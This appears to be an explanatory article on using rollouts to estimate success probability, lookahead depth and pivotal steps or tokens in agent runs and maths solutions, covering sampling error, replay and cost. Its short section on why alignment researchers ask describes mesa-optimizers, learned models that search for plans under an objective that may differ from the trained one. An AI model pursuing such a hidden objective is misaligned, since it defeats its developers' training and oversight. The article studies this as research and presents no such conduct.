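# Measuring lookahead and decisive steps in agent trajectories with rollouts

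## Task length, lookahead and the chance of success

An AI agent, usually a language model connected to tools, carries out a task as a series of actions. It runs a command or opens a page, reads the result and acts again. Researchers call tasks long-horizon if they take many such actions, or many hours of a person's work. Length measures how much there is to do, but it is a poor guide to how far ahead an agent has to think to choose its next action well, or to how many of its actions had any real influence on the result. Researchers can estimate both with rollouts, an old technique from game-playing programs and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward). They stop a run at a chosen point, let an agent finish it many times from there, and count the successes.

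### What length leaves out

The best-known measure of task length is the time a human takes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has people complete each task as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. The paper behind the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), acknowledges that human time predicts an agent's success imperfectly. In a later note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because of the models' poor vision. Poor vision has little to do with planning, so a short horizon need not mean weak lookahead. A statistical critique, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*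 (2026), raises the possibility that human time is the wrong label for tasks altogether.

Counting the agent's actions has a different problem, because the count depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. In its running example, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. The two that matter renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person, and the others changed nothing outside the agent.

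One remedy is to count the fewest actions that an ideal agent would need. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* and get eight for finding and buying a pair of headphones under $200. They count nested decisions separately. Using the minimum excludes an agent's wasted actions, but a task can still have a count of eight when every click is obvious. Some of their methods for lengthening a task, such as inserting permission checks, add actions without clearly requiring the agent to look further ahead.

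Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, come closer. They study terminal tasks, in which an agent types shell commands, and ask how many turns have to happen in sequence because the agent must read one output before it can write the next command. To estimate this they tell the agent that it has at most 1, 2, 3, 5 or more turns, stop it at the cap, and record the smallest cap under which the task passes. Of 296 solved tasks from four machine-generated datasets, 278 passed within three turns. For one of those datasets, TMax, the developers had reported an average of 16.3 turns; the median under a cap was 1, meaning that a model wrote every command at once and read nothing. (The sample held 610 machine-generated tasks, and the statistics cover only the solved ones, so the deepest may be missing.)

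The depth measure also predicts difficulty better than turn counts do. On 105 solved tasks written or reviewed by people, other models had lower pass rates on deeper tasks, even after correcting for the amount of work (rank correlation −0.31). The ordinary turn count, corrected for depth, had no relation to pass rates. However, this kind of depth measures rounds of reading rather than foresight. An agent that reads a strange error message and fixes the cause uses up a round without foreseeing anything, while a chess problem answered in a single reply takes one round but may require a great deal of foresight.

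### Policies, rollouts and values

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) defines most of the terms needed to measure foresight and influence directly. Its definitions are for agents that collect rewards along the way. For a task that ends in a pass or a fail, we can set the reward to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so that the expected reward is the probability of success.

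- A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each next action in a situation. For a language model the situation is the text it has in front of it: $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the probability of action $a$ after history $h$.
- A *trajectory*, or run, is the full sequence of observations and actions from the start of a task to its end: $\tau = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_T, a_T)$. A checker gives it a score $R$ of 1 or 0.
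- A *prefix* is the part of a trajectory up to a chosen point, with the next action still open: $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$.
- A *rollout* is a continuation sampled from a prefix to the end of the task and then scored: $h_t \rightarrow (a_t, o_{t+1}, \dots, a_T) \rightarrow R$.
- The *base policy*, $b$, is the policy that produces the rollouts: $a_i \sim b(\cdot \mid h_i)$ for every $i \geq t$. It need not be the policy that produced the prefix.
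- The *success probability*, $V$, is the share of rollouts from a prefix that would succeed if one sampled infinitely many: $V^b(h) = \Pr(R = 1 \mid h, \text{ then } b)$. A finite number of rollouts gives an estimate, with sampling error.
- The *action value*, $Q$, is the success probability after a given action, with the base policy in charge from then on: $Q^b(h, a) = \Pr(R = 1 \mid h, a, \text{ then } b)$.
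- The *action gap* is the difference in $Q$ between the best action and the next best: $\Delta^b(h) = Q^b(h, a^*) - Q^b(h, a')$, where $a^*$ is the best action and $a'$ the best of those that do not tie with it.

The success probability at a point is the average of the action values there, weighted by how often the base policy picks each action: $V^b(h) = \sum_a b(a \mid h)\, Q^b(h, a)$.

### Three questions about a run

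With these quantities, one can ask which step changed the chance of success, when the outcome settled, and how many actions ahead one must search to choose well. These questions are easy to confuse because they all have the same answer in a dramatic enough example. The answers differ in three invented tasks, each ten actions long. Here, a step is pivotal if it changes $V$ by more than 0.2, and the outcome is settled once $V$ stays within 0.1 of either 0 or 1. Lookahead depth, $k$, is the number of actions ahead one must search, trying every combination, before rollouts can identify the best next action.

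Suppose a task is a checklist of ten obvious steps. The base policy gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single slip fails the task. $V$ starts at $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90, and rises by roughly 0.01 with each correct step. A successful run has no pivotal step, since success was already likely at the start. In a failed run, the slip is pivotal at whichever step it occurs. Trying each possible first action once and rolling out from there is enough to choose well, because the correct action has a $Q$ of about 0.91 and a slip has a $Q$ of 0.

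*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports how many simple steps of a running sum a model can execute in one turn and still be right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude-4 Sonnet 432. If errors are independent, GPT-5 makes about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude-4 Sonnet about one in 2,000, which is a large difference in reliability.

Now suppose the agent must restore a database from one of two backups at step 2, and one backup lacks a table, which goes unnoticed until the final check. The other nine steps are routine. The base policy picks each backup half the time, then succeeds in 95% of rollouts from the complete one and 5% from the other. Step 2 therefore moves $V$ from 0.50 to either 0.95 or 0.05, and in 95% of runs the final outcome is the one that the choice of backup made likely.

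Yet the lookahead depth is still 1, because rollouts run to the end of the task and so pick up distant consequences without any search. If we try each backup and roll out from there, a handful of rollouts is enough to reveal the action gap of 0.90, even though the missing table does no visible harm for another eight steps. Laidlaw and colleagues make the same point with an example in which delaying every reward to the end of the episode leaves the problem no harder by their measure.

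Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found something like this fork in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. They had the model LLaMA 3.1 8B answer questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and identified traps, which are moves that look best by a local score but lead somewhere bad. Simple and more far-sighted strategies did equally well when the researchers forced the correct first move, and all of them failed after a forced trap. This suggests that early forks can decide a run, but it isn't much evidence about how common they are, because the study used a small model in a tidy environment where a valid path always exists.

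A combination lock behaves differently. It has ten wheels of ten digits and opens on only one sequence, and the base policy turns the wheels at random. At the start $V$ is one in ten billion. The correct first digit raises it to one in a billion, so the action gap is one billionth. In principle $k$ is 1 here too, because enough rollouts would reveal the correct digit's tiny advantage. In practice, seeing one success takes about a billion rollouts, which is too many to run. Searching the first $k$ digits exhaustively and rolling out the rest means trying $10^k$ sequences with about $10^{10-k}$ rollouts each, so the total is about ten billion rollouts whatever $k$ is. For this reason, the effective horizon of Laidlaw and colleagues combines the number of sequences and the rollouts per sequence in one number. With a budget of a thousand rollouts per sequence, $k$ is about 7.

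| Successful run of ten actions | $V$ at the start | Largest change in $V$ | Outcome settles | Action gap | $k$ at 1,000 rollouts per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 0.90 | 0.01, at any step | before step 1 | 0.91 at step 1 | 1 |
| Choice of backup | 0.50 | 0.45, at step 2 | step 2 | 0.90 at step 2 | 1 |
| Combination lock | 0.0000000001 | 0.90, at step 10 | step 10 | 0.000000001 at step 1 | about 7 |

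All ten digits of the lock were equally necessary, but the last one counts as pivotal and gets nearly all the credit because nine correct digits only bring $V$ up to 0.1. A ratio would give the digits equal credit, since each multiplies the chance of success by ten. "Pivotal" therefore describes only how much a step changed the chance of success when it was taken, not its overall importance.

Lookahead depth $k$ measures how much search must be added to the base policy's own behaviour, not how much computation a model needs when it has to commit to an answer without acting. In the puzzle used in *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), for example, identical branches lead out from a centre, and a model must name the first node on the way to a given endpoint. No local clue helps, so the model has to trace the whole path internally before it answers. But an agent that could walk the graph would only need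 to try each branch and keep going, so $k$ would be 1.

### Why alignment researchers ask

One argument in AI alignment holds that long tasks favour models that search internally. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, coined "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some objective, which may differ from the one it was trained on. They link such search to diverse, branching environments and to pressure for compact solutions, and their toy model includes the number of distinct situations but not the number of steps. *Institutional AI* (2026) also lists tasks that require planning or strategic reasoning as a pressure towards internal search. Whether long tasks favour such search therefore depends on how much lookahead they require, and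 a long checklist may require hardly any. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with irreversible moves, is more likely to favour it. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found an internal plan that predicted their network's actions about 50 steps in advance, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) presents a Sokoban network as a "model organism of mesa-optimization".

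### The same task under another base policy

Every number in the table depends on the policy as well as the task. If the base policy in the backup example picked the complete backup 99% of the time, $V$ before step 2 would be 0.94 and the correct choice would raise it only to 0.95. Step 2 would no longer be pivotal, even though the actions in the run are the same. The action gap would still be 0.90, because $Q$ depends only on what happens after the choice. A policy that notices the missing table and goes back for it would shrink the action gap too. A better model can also make the same task shallower. For example, if the lock's combination is in a file that the agent has already opened, a policy that uses the file opens the lock nearly every time without having to search.

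More rollouts do not always reduce $k$. A policy might know every digit of the combination except the fourth, which it always gets wrong. This policy is far better informed than a random one, but every rollout fails until the search covers the first four digits, so $k$ stays at 4 however many rollouts are run.

This dependence appears whenever researchers change the model. Laidlaw and colleagues recalculated their bounds for 82 environments after replacing the random policy with pre-trained ones. Huang and colleagues use turn caps, which don't involve rollouts as defined here. When they added a second model to their measurement, the estimated depth fell for a quarter of the existing tasks they tried it on.

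Task length can also affect lookahead depth through the base policy's error rate. If the checklist grows to 1,000 steps and the policy still gets each step right 99% of the time, $V$ at the start falls to about 0.00004, or one success in about 23,000 rollouts. With a thousand rollouts per sequence, one would have to search more than 300 actions ahead to find the best first step, even though none of the steps is hard. If the policy's reliability rises to 99.99% per step, $V$ returns to 0.90 and the lookahead depth is 1.

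## Estimating the chance of success from a partial run

A finished run shows only one of the ways in which it could have continued from any given point, so researchers have to sample others to estimate the success probability $V$. The procedure is much the same for a written solution to a maths problem and for an agent's session at a terminal:

1. Choose a prefix $h$ and restore the situation at its end. For plain text, this just means giving the model the text again. For an agent, it also means putting the files, programs and web pages back as they were.
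2. Let the base policy $b$ finish the task from there $N$ separate times.
3. Score each continuation with the same checker, so that $R_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
4. Take the mean: $\hat V^b(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i$.

Researchers measure the effect of one step by estimating $V$ just before and just after it, then subtracting. Each estimate is an average over randomly sampled rollouts, which is called a Monte Carlo estimate. It is unbiased, meaning that it would average out to $V$ over many repetitions, if the rollouts are independent and come from the base policy.

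These conditions are easy to break by accident. If 64 rollouts share a working directory, the first one to fix the bug fixes it for all the others. A cap on length turns slow successes into failures, so the rollouts estimate $V$ for a policy that has to finish sooner. The sampling settings are also part of the policy, including temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. With the same tools, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of them at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, so rollouts at the wrong temperature would have measured a noticeably different agent.

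### Step labels for mathematics

AlphaGo, the 2016 Go program, used rollouts to help choose its moves. The "vine" variant of TRPO, a 2015 reinforcement learning algorithm, used them to estimate values in the middle of a run. This requires an environment that can be reset to an intermediate state. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues point out in *VinePPO* (2024) that such environments are rare in reinforcement learning. The popular Gym toolkit, for example, only allows resets to the start. When a language model is writing a solution, the state is just the text so far, so one can return to any intermediate state by giving the model that text again.

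An early use of this estimate with language models was to reduce human labelling. A process reward model scores every step of a solution rather than only the final answer, so training one requires a label for every step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, labelled about 440,000 solutions automatically by having a "completer" model (their base policy) finish each solution eight times from each step. Their soft label is $\hat V$, the share of completions that reach the right answer. Their hard label is 1 if at least one completion reaches it and 0 otherwise.

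Wang, Li and colleagues also labelled 160 steps by hand, all from grade-school problems. With four completions per step, hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were right 86% of the time. Adding more completions made the hard labels less accurate but moved the soft labels closer to the human ones. Suppose a step contains a mistake that the completer corrects in 10% of completions. The hard label would wrongly mark the step as correct 34% of the time with four completions, 57% with eight and almost always with 64. The soft label would stay around 0.1 and become more precise as completions were added.

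*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, an algorithm that does the labelling with much less compute. It finds the first mistake in a wrong solution by repeatedly halving the section that could contain it, running eight rollouts from each midpoint. It stores the rollouts in a tree so that later searches can reuse them. OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, while running rollouts after every step produced 200,000 with the same compute.

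The halving assumes that if all eight rollouts fail, the mistake has probably already happened. On a hard problem, eight failures are only weak evidence of that. If the completer succeeds 10% of the time from a prefix with no mistakes, all eight rollouts fail 43% of the time. To limit such errors, Luo and colleagues filtered out questions that were too hard or too easy for the model, but they acknowledge that false positives and negatives remain. In their tests, a reward model trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels. Wang, Li and colleagues had found no substantial difference between the two kinds of label.

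PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, normally trains a second network to predict $V$. Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced that network's predictions during training with the mean outcome of nine rollouts per reasoning step. They compared both methods with a reference value from 256 rollouts. The share of estimates within 0.05 of the reference rose to at most 65% for the network, compared with 70–90% for the nine-rollout means.

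This is a surprisingly good result for nine rollouts. If $V$ is 0.5, the closest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, which both miss by more than 0.05. So $V$ was probably close to 0 or 1 for most prefixes, which fits another finding in the paper, that most steps barely changed the chance of success. Small samples can also work in training because the errors average out over many steps, but that doesn't help someone who wants to know what happened at step 31 of one run.

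### How noisy the labels are

Later results are less favorable to Monte Carlo labels. *SPARE* (2025) repeated the procedure on grade-school problems and got a similar accuracy, 87.3%. But *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared reward models on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in solutions. Models trained on human labels did best with the least data, those trained on labels from a language model judge came second, and those trained on Monte Carlo labels did worst despite having the most data. According to *SCAN* (2025), models quickly overfit the noise in Monte Carlo labels, which limits the benefit of adding more.

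However, some of what these papers count as noise is not an error in $\hat V$. *Athena* (2025) notes that a strong completer can reach the right answer from a wrong step, while a weak one may fail even from a right step, so it keeps only the labels on which both completers agree. This makes sense for judging whether the step is correct. But the completers have different success probabilities from the same prefix, so both estimates may be accurate even when they differ. A wrong step need not be pivotal if the base policy reliably corrects the mistake, and a correct step can lower $V$ if it starts an approach that the policy can't finish.

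The choice of completer matters a lot. Wang, Li and colleagues found that larger completers gave labels closer to human labels, and that a completer not trained on the test questions did much worse than one that was.

### Sampling error and false jumps

The other part of the noise comes from the finite number of rollouts, and it affects $\hat V$ whatever one uses it for. If the true success probability is $p$, the standard error of the estimate (the typical size of its random error) is

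$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

The standard error of the estimate is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 0.063 for 64 rollouts, 0.050 for 100 and 0.022 for 529. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. The error of a difference between two such estimates is about 1.4 times as large, because both are noisy.

In the invented backup task, choosing the complete backup raised $V$ from 0.50 to 0.95. With 64 rollouts on each side of that choice, the change is more than six standard errors. Each correct step of the checklist raised $V$ by about 0.01. A change that small would need around 7,000 rollouts on each side of the step to reach two standard errors.

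The formula fails when every rollout has the same result. If none of 64 rollouts succeeds, $\hat V = 0$ and the formula gives a standard error of zero, but the true $V$ could be as high as about 0.046 at 95% confidence. If none of eight succeeds, the upper limit is 0.31. We could not distinguish the combination lock from an impossible task using these results.

The number of comparisons creates a bigger problem. Suppose $V$ stays at 0.5 throughout a run with 144 positions, so that no step has any effect. With 64 rollouts per estimate, a jump of 0.2 in either direction is 2.3 standard errors and has a probability of about 2.4% at any one position. Over 144 positions, that makes about 3.4 false jumps. With 100 rollouts, the expected number is about 0.7. (These figures use the normal approximation.)

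| Rollouts per estimate | Standard error at $V = 0.5$ | Standard error of a difference | False jumps of 0.2 over 144 positions | Typical largest false jump | Cost for a 50-step run, in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.063 | 0.088 | 3.4 | 0.25 | about 1,570 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 2,450 |
| 529 | 0.022 | 0.031 | practically none | 0.09 | about 12,960 |

False jumps are most common where the outcome is most uncertain. If $V$ were 0.9 throughout, we would expect only about 0.02 false jumps at 64 rollouts. False jumps also tend to come in pairs, because neighbouring comparisons share an estimate. If that estimate is too low by chance, a harmful step appears to be followed immediately by a helpful one, which is easy to mistake for an agent making an error and correcting it.

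### Why the largest jump is too large

The biggest jump measured in a run is usually an overestimate, even when the jump is real, because it tends to come from a step where noise added to the effect. For example, suppose a step truly lowers $V$ by 0.15, from 0.575 to 0.425. With 64 rollouts per estimate, its measured drop exceeds 0.2 a little over a quarter of the time, and in those cases it averages about 0.25. A report that lists only drops above 0.2 would therefore exaggerate this one by about two thirds on average.

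A related bias affects studies that compare the whole spread of final answers before and after a step. They often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)},$$

where $P(a)$ and $Q(a)$ are the probabilities of final answer $a$ after and before the step. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Two finite samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly, so plugging in the observed shares gives a positive number even if the step did nothing. With $K$ possible answers, each reasonably common, and $N$ rollouts on each side, the excess is roughly $(K-1)/N$ in natural-log units. For ten answers and 100 rollouts, that is 0.09. A real change in the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7 has a divergence of only 0.08. If an answer appears after the step but never before it, the estimate is infinite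 unless one adds a small count to every answer. Comparing two batches of rollouts from the same prefix shows roughly how much of a measured divergence is due to sampling.

Choosing candidate steps with one batch of rollouts and measuring them with a new batch removes the selection bias in the size of a jump. The luck that got a step onto the list doesn't affect the new rollouts, so the second estimate is unbiased. Retesting also removes most of the false candidates. Of the 3.4 false jumps at 64 rollouts, only about 0.04 would reach 0.2 in the same direction again. The second round takes relatively little compute because it covers just a few steps.

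One can also make the threshold depend on the noise. A fixed threshold of 0.2 is lenient where $V$ is near 0.5 and needlessly strict near 0 or 1. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, instead flag a drop only if

$$\hat V_{\text{before}} - \hat V_{\text{after}} > 0.1 + 1.645 \times \text{SE of the difference}.$$

At 64 rollouts per estimate, the threshold ranges from 0.18 to 0.24. In the run of 144 positions with $V$ at 0.5, this threshold would cut the expected number of false drops from 1.7 to about 0.5. The factor 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence in a single test, so false alarms still accumulate over a long run. To keep the chance of any false jump, up or down, below 5% over all 144 positions, the threshold would have to be about 0.32 at 64 rollouts, or 0.11 at 529.

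### What the rollouts cost

A rollout from a late prefix is shorter than one from the start, but this only halves the bill. For a run of $T$ steps with $N$ rollouts after each, and assuming that the rollouts end at about the same length as the original run, the total number of new steps is

$$N \sum_{t=1}^{T} (T - t) = \frac{N\,T(T-1)}{2}.$$

Running 64 rollouts after every step of a 50-step run takes 78,400 steps, or about 1,570 full runs, if each rollout also ends at step 50. Doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the number of rollout steps. Ko and colleagues rolled out after every token of 1,610 maths solutions, which took 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors, or about two and a half hours per solution. The average was seven and a half hours for competition problems, which have much longer solutions.

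Agents can be slower still. In *ProAct*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a language model to play games such as 2048 and Sokoban, and report that a four-billion-parameter model takes 3 to 6 seconds to reason about and choose each action. At that speed, running the 78,400 steps one after another would take 65 to 131 hours. Yu and colleagues therefore use a lightweight random policy for the rollouts.

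Their shortcut makes rollouts fast enough to use in training, and they describe the resulting values as suboptimal but low in variance. It also changes the base policy, so the values estimate how well a random player would do from that position. A position that the language model could easily win may get a very low value, and two moves that differ greatly for the model may get the same value.

*Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (2025) combines the estimate at each step with the estimate at the next. This lowers the variance without additional sampling and, according to the paper, keeps the estimate unbiased. The method suits training reward models but is less suitable for finding pivotal steps, because it shrinks real jumps between steps. If a quarter of the weight in the earlier estimate goes to the later one, a jump of 0.4 becomes 0.3.

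Another option is to take more rollouts after some steps than others. Taking 16 rollouts after each step of a 50-step run requires as many steps as 392 full runs. This would usually detect a change in the chance of success as large as the one at the choice of backup, but would often miss smaller changes. One could then take more rollouts around the steps where a large change seems likely.

### Restoring the environment

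All of this assumes one can return to the middle of a run. When an agent has been acting on a real system, one of the two main ways to do so is to save a snapshot of the state and start each rollout from a fresh copy of it. This is easy for a board game. For a software task, copying the files may not be enough, because the state can also include a running server, an open debugging session or data in memory. In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) call an environment non-serializable if its intermediate states can't easily be saved and restored. Their main example is the Docker container, a packaged software environment that many coding benchmarks use.

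The alternative is to start a clean environment and replay the logged actions in order up to the chosen point. In the 50-step example, this adds 78,400 tool executions, though the model doesn't have to generate the replayed actions. The actions should come from the log, not from asking the model again at temperature 0, because Bjarnason and colleagues found that temperature 0 does not make agents repeatable. Over ten runs with identical settings, the share of issues that one model solved ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. They attribute the variation to both the environments and the software that runs the model.

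Replaying a log of actions avoids randomness in the model but not in the environment. A command may install a newer version of a package, or a test may depend on the clock. The history in the agent's context then no longer matches the state of the environment. Comparing each new output with the logged one catches many of these mismatches, but it also flags harmless differences, such as timestamps, and misses changes to files that no command has printed. Some actions also affect systems outside the environment. For example, replaying a run in which the agent sent an email sends the email again, unless the researchers replace the mail server with a simulated one.

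Faulty replay biases the estimates, so taking more rollouts doesn't help. Suppose each replayed action has a 1% chance of breaking the environment in a way that makes success impossible, and the true $V$ is 0.9 throughout. After 50 replayed actions, only about 60% of the environments still work, so $\hat V$ falls to about 0.54. The plot would suggest that the agent was gradually reducing its chance of success, even though the true $V$ never changed. A simple check is to replay a complete successful run several times and see how often it still passes.

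If neither method works, one can avoid going back. Zainullina and colleagues used a learned estimate of action values to compare possible next actions, looking one step ahead, and to choose among several complete runs. Together, these two techniques doubled the average success rate of a fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified, to 40.8%. Both rely on predicted values rather than values measured with rollouts.

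Without restoration, one can still measure $V$ at the start by running the task from scratch many times. But waiting for new runs to pass through the same intermediate point by chance would rarely work. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same agent on the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens.

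## Finding the tokens that change the outcome

Language models write one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, so a single token is the smallest step whose effect rollouts can measure. Rolling out after every token of a long response takes a lot of compute. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) introduced pivotal-token search, which takes less compute, and used it to make training data for Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model phi-4.

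### Pivotal-token search

The search takes a finished response and a threshold, $p_{\text{gap}}$, for how much a token must change $V$ to count as pivotal. It has four steps:

1. Estimate $V$ before the first token of the response and after the last one.
2. If the two estimates differ by less than $p_{\text{gap}}$, drop the segment.
3. If they differ by at least $p_{\text{gap}}$ and the segment is a single token, record that token as pivotal.
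4. Otherwise, split the segment in half, estimate $V$ at the split, and repeat from step 2 for each half.

The program stores every estimate, and the end of one segment is the start of the next, so each split needs only one new batch of rollouts.

Suppose a response has 256 tokens, $V$ is 0.3 until token 100 raises it to 0.8, and the estimates are exact. The first two estimates differ by 0.5, so the search splits the response after token 128. $V$ is already 0.8 there, which rules out the second half. The next split, after token 64, gives 0.3 and rules out tokens 1 to 64. Narrowing 256 tokens to one takes eight splits, so the search needs 10 estimates, while rolling out at every position would need 257. At 64 rollouts per estimate, that is 640 rollouts instead of 16,448. If another token in the second half also raised $V$ by more than the threshold, the search would need 17 estimates.

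The saving comes from comparing only the ends of each segment, and this can hide pivotal tokens. If $V$ starts a segment at 0.5, rises to 0.9 at one token and falls back to 0.5 at a later one, both tokens are pivotal. But the ends agree, so the search drops the segment. A mistake followed by a correction produces the same pattern upside down. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that the search is only sure to find every pivotal token if $V$ moves in nearly one direction over the response. (They also say that it finds only pivotal tokens, which is true of exact values but not of noisy estimates.)

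### Routes rather than mistakes

For their main illustration, Abdin and colleagues ran 529 completions after every token of a GPT-4o solution to a problem from MATH, a set of competition questions. The chance of success was 0.31 at the start. The token "negative" made success likely, and "(a)" later put it at risk again; each changed $V$ by at least 0.2. GPT-4o sampled both tokens even though others were more probable. It gave "negative" a probability of 0.31, when its most probable token was "product", and "(a)" a probability of 0.12, when its most probable token was "(b)".

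This matters for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make an accepted response more likely and a rejected one less likely. If the whole GPT-4o solution were the accepted response, DPO would also reinforce "(a)" quite strongly, because the token was improbable. Abdin and colleagues instead built pairs that share a prefix and differ in one token, where the accepted token raises $V$ and the rejected one lowers it. They used only questions with an initial success probability between 0.2 and 0.8, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy or very hard questions.

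A training round with about 250,000 pairs, nearly all from this search, raised phi-4's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 47.3 to 53.6. Its MATH score rose from 77.1 to 80.5, but its score for following instructions fell from 66.2 to 63.0. Abdin and colleagues did not report a comparison with pairs built at random positions, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from choosing pivotal tokens.

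Many of the pivotal tokens were not mistakes. In one algebra problem, phi-4 could either cross-multiply or multiply both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, but phi-4 was more reliable when it cross-multiplied. In a physics problem, it did better when it followed the word "Given" with "the" than with "that". Either word is correct, but they lead into different lines of reasoning, and phi-4 finishes one more reliably than the other. Another model might do equally well on both.

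### Forks and points of no return

A token can also change which answer a model gives without changing how likely the answer is to be correct. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for such changes in GPT-3.5. They started with the response the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. At each position, they swapped in every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten, and sampled 30 continuations from each. They then weighted the final answers by the tokens' probabilities to get a distribution of answers at each position.

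To find sudden changes, they measured how far this distribution had moved from the initial one and fitted a Bayesian change-point model, which tests whether a series is better explained with or without breaks. They used 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The model found at least one break in 63% of responses on a task about joining the last letters of names, 43% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, 27% on grade-school maths and none on a coin-flip puzzle.

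When GPT-3.5 answered a question about an actress, the most common outcome across continuations was the correct answer, Robin Tunney, until token 34. At that token the model wrote "Mia", and the most common outcome became Mia Sara. In one maths solution, the likely outcome changed at an opening parenthesis, which seems an unlikely place for a decision.

Some of the smaller forks may be noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two eight-billion-parameter models, using 200 samples per alternative and 1,000 for a couple of questions. The curves became smooth except at a few sharp forks, and the remaining error shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as sampling noise would. Smoothing the curves between detected forks made 30 samples about as accurate as 100, though at the largest forks it was slightly worse than the raw data. But with 30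 samples, measuring every 16 tokens instead of every four more than doubled the error near forks, because it mostly missed them.

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied only wrong solutions, all written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model. They ran 64 rollouts after every token and defined the critical token as the first one after which no rollout succeeds and the success rate stays below 5% for the rest of the solution. They found a critical token in each of the 100 solutions from MATH and in 99 of the 100 from the grade-school math set GSM8K. This is expected because nearly every rollout will fail once the model has written a wrong final answer.

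In 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions, the critical token was not the one that human annotators had marked as the error. On MATH, it came before the marked error 56 times and after it 31 times. As with the step labels for mathematics, a mistake and a drop in $V$ need not occur at the same place.

Lin and colleagues then blocked the critical token and made the model choose a different one. About 30% of the new continuations succeeded. By definition, none succeed when the critical token stays, so a fairer comparison is with replacing other tokens. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) makes this comparison for critical tokens found by a different method, and reports that replacing them improved accuracy more than replacing random tokens did.

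This definition picks out the end of a decline in $V$ rather than its cause. If one token lowers $V$ from 0.6 to 0.03 and the next lowers it to 0, the second is the critical token, even though the first caused nearly all of the drop.

To avoid rollouts, Lin and colleagues also trained one model on correct solutions and another on wrong ones, then flagged tokens to which the second model assigned a much higher probability than the first. On GSM8K, this took as little as 0.002% of the compute that rollouts needed, but it measures how typical a token is of wrong solutions, not how much it changes the outcome of the solution being examined.

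### Cliff tokens

Ko and colleagues looked for tokens where $V$ drops sharply, which they call cliff tokens. They gave 230 maths problems to each of seven models with up to eight billion parameters. Each model wrote one solution per problem, and the researchers kept every solution unedited, whether right or wrong. They ran 64 rollouts after each token, stopping once $V$ had stayed at zero for 20 tokens to save compute, and flagged drops that exceeded the noise-adjusted threshold described in the previous section. They found 709 cliff tokens in 358 of the 1,610 solutions (22%).

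Some cliffs are plain errors. While factorising 1,092, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a second 7 where it needed a 3, and most continuations from there failed. A cliff can also occur at a token that isn't a plain error. In a Qwen3-4B solution to a competition problem, one token lowered $V$ from 0.69 to 0.34 and another lowered it from 0.44 to 0.16, but neither was the arithmetic mistake. The model later wrote "But wait" and corrected its working, and $V$ recovered to 0.80.

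To test whether cliffs cause failures, Ko and colleagues ran new rollouts from just before and just after the first cliff token in each solution. For Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions to grade-school problems, 60% of rollouts succeeded when started before the token and 23% when started after it, a difference of 37 percentage points (95% interval 23 to 50). For Qwen3-4B on the same set, the figures were 38% and 36%, but they came from only four solutions.

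With the cliff deleted, at least one of 64 attempts succeeded for every wrong solution, compared with 86% of them on average when the cliff was kept. The perfect score is to be expected, because a token could only be flagged if the estimated $V$ before it was at least 0.18, and 64 failures in a row are almost impossible at that success rate.

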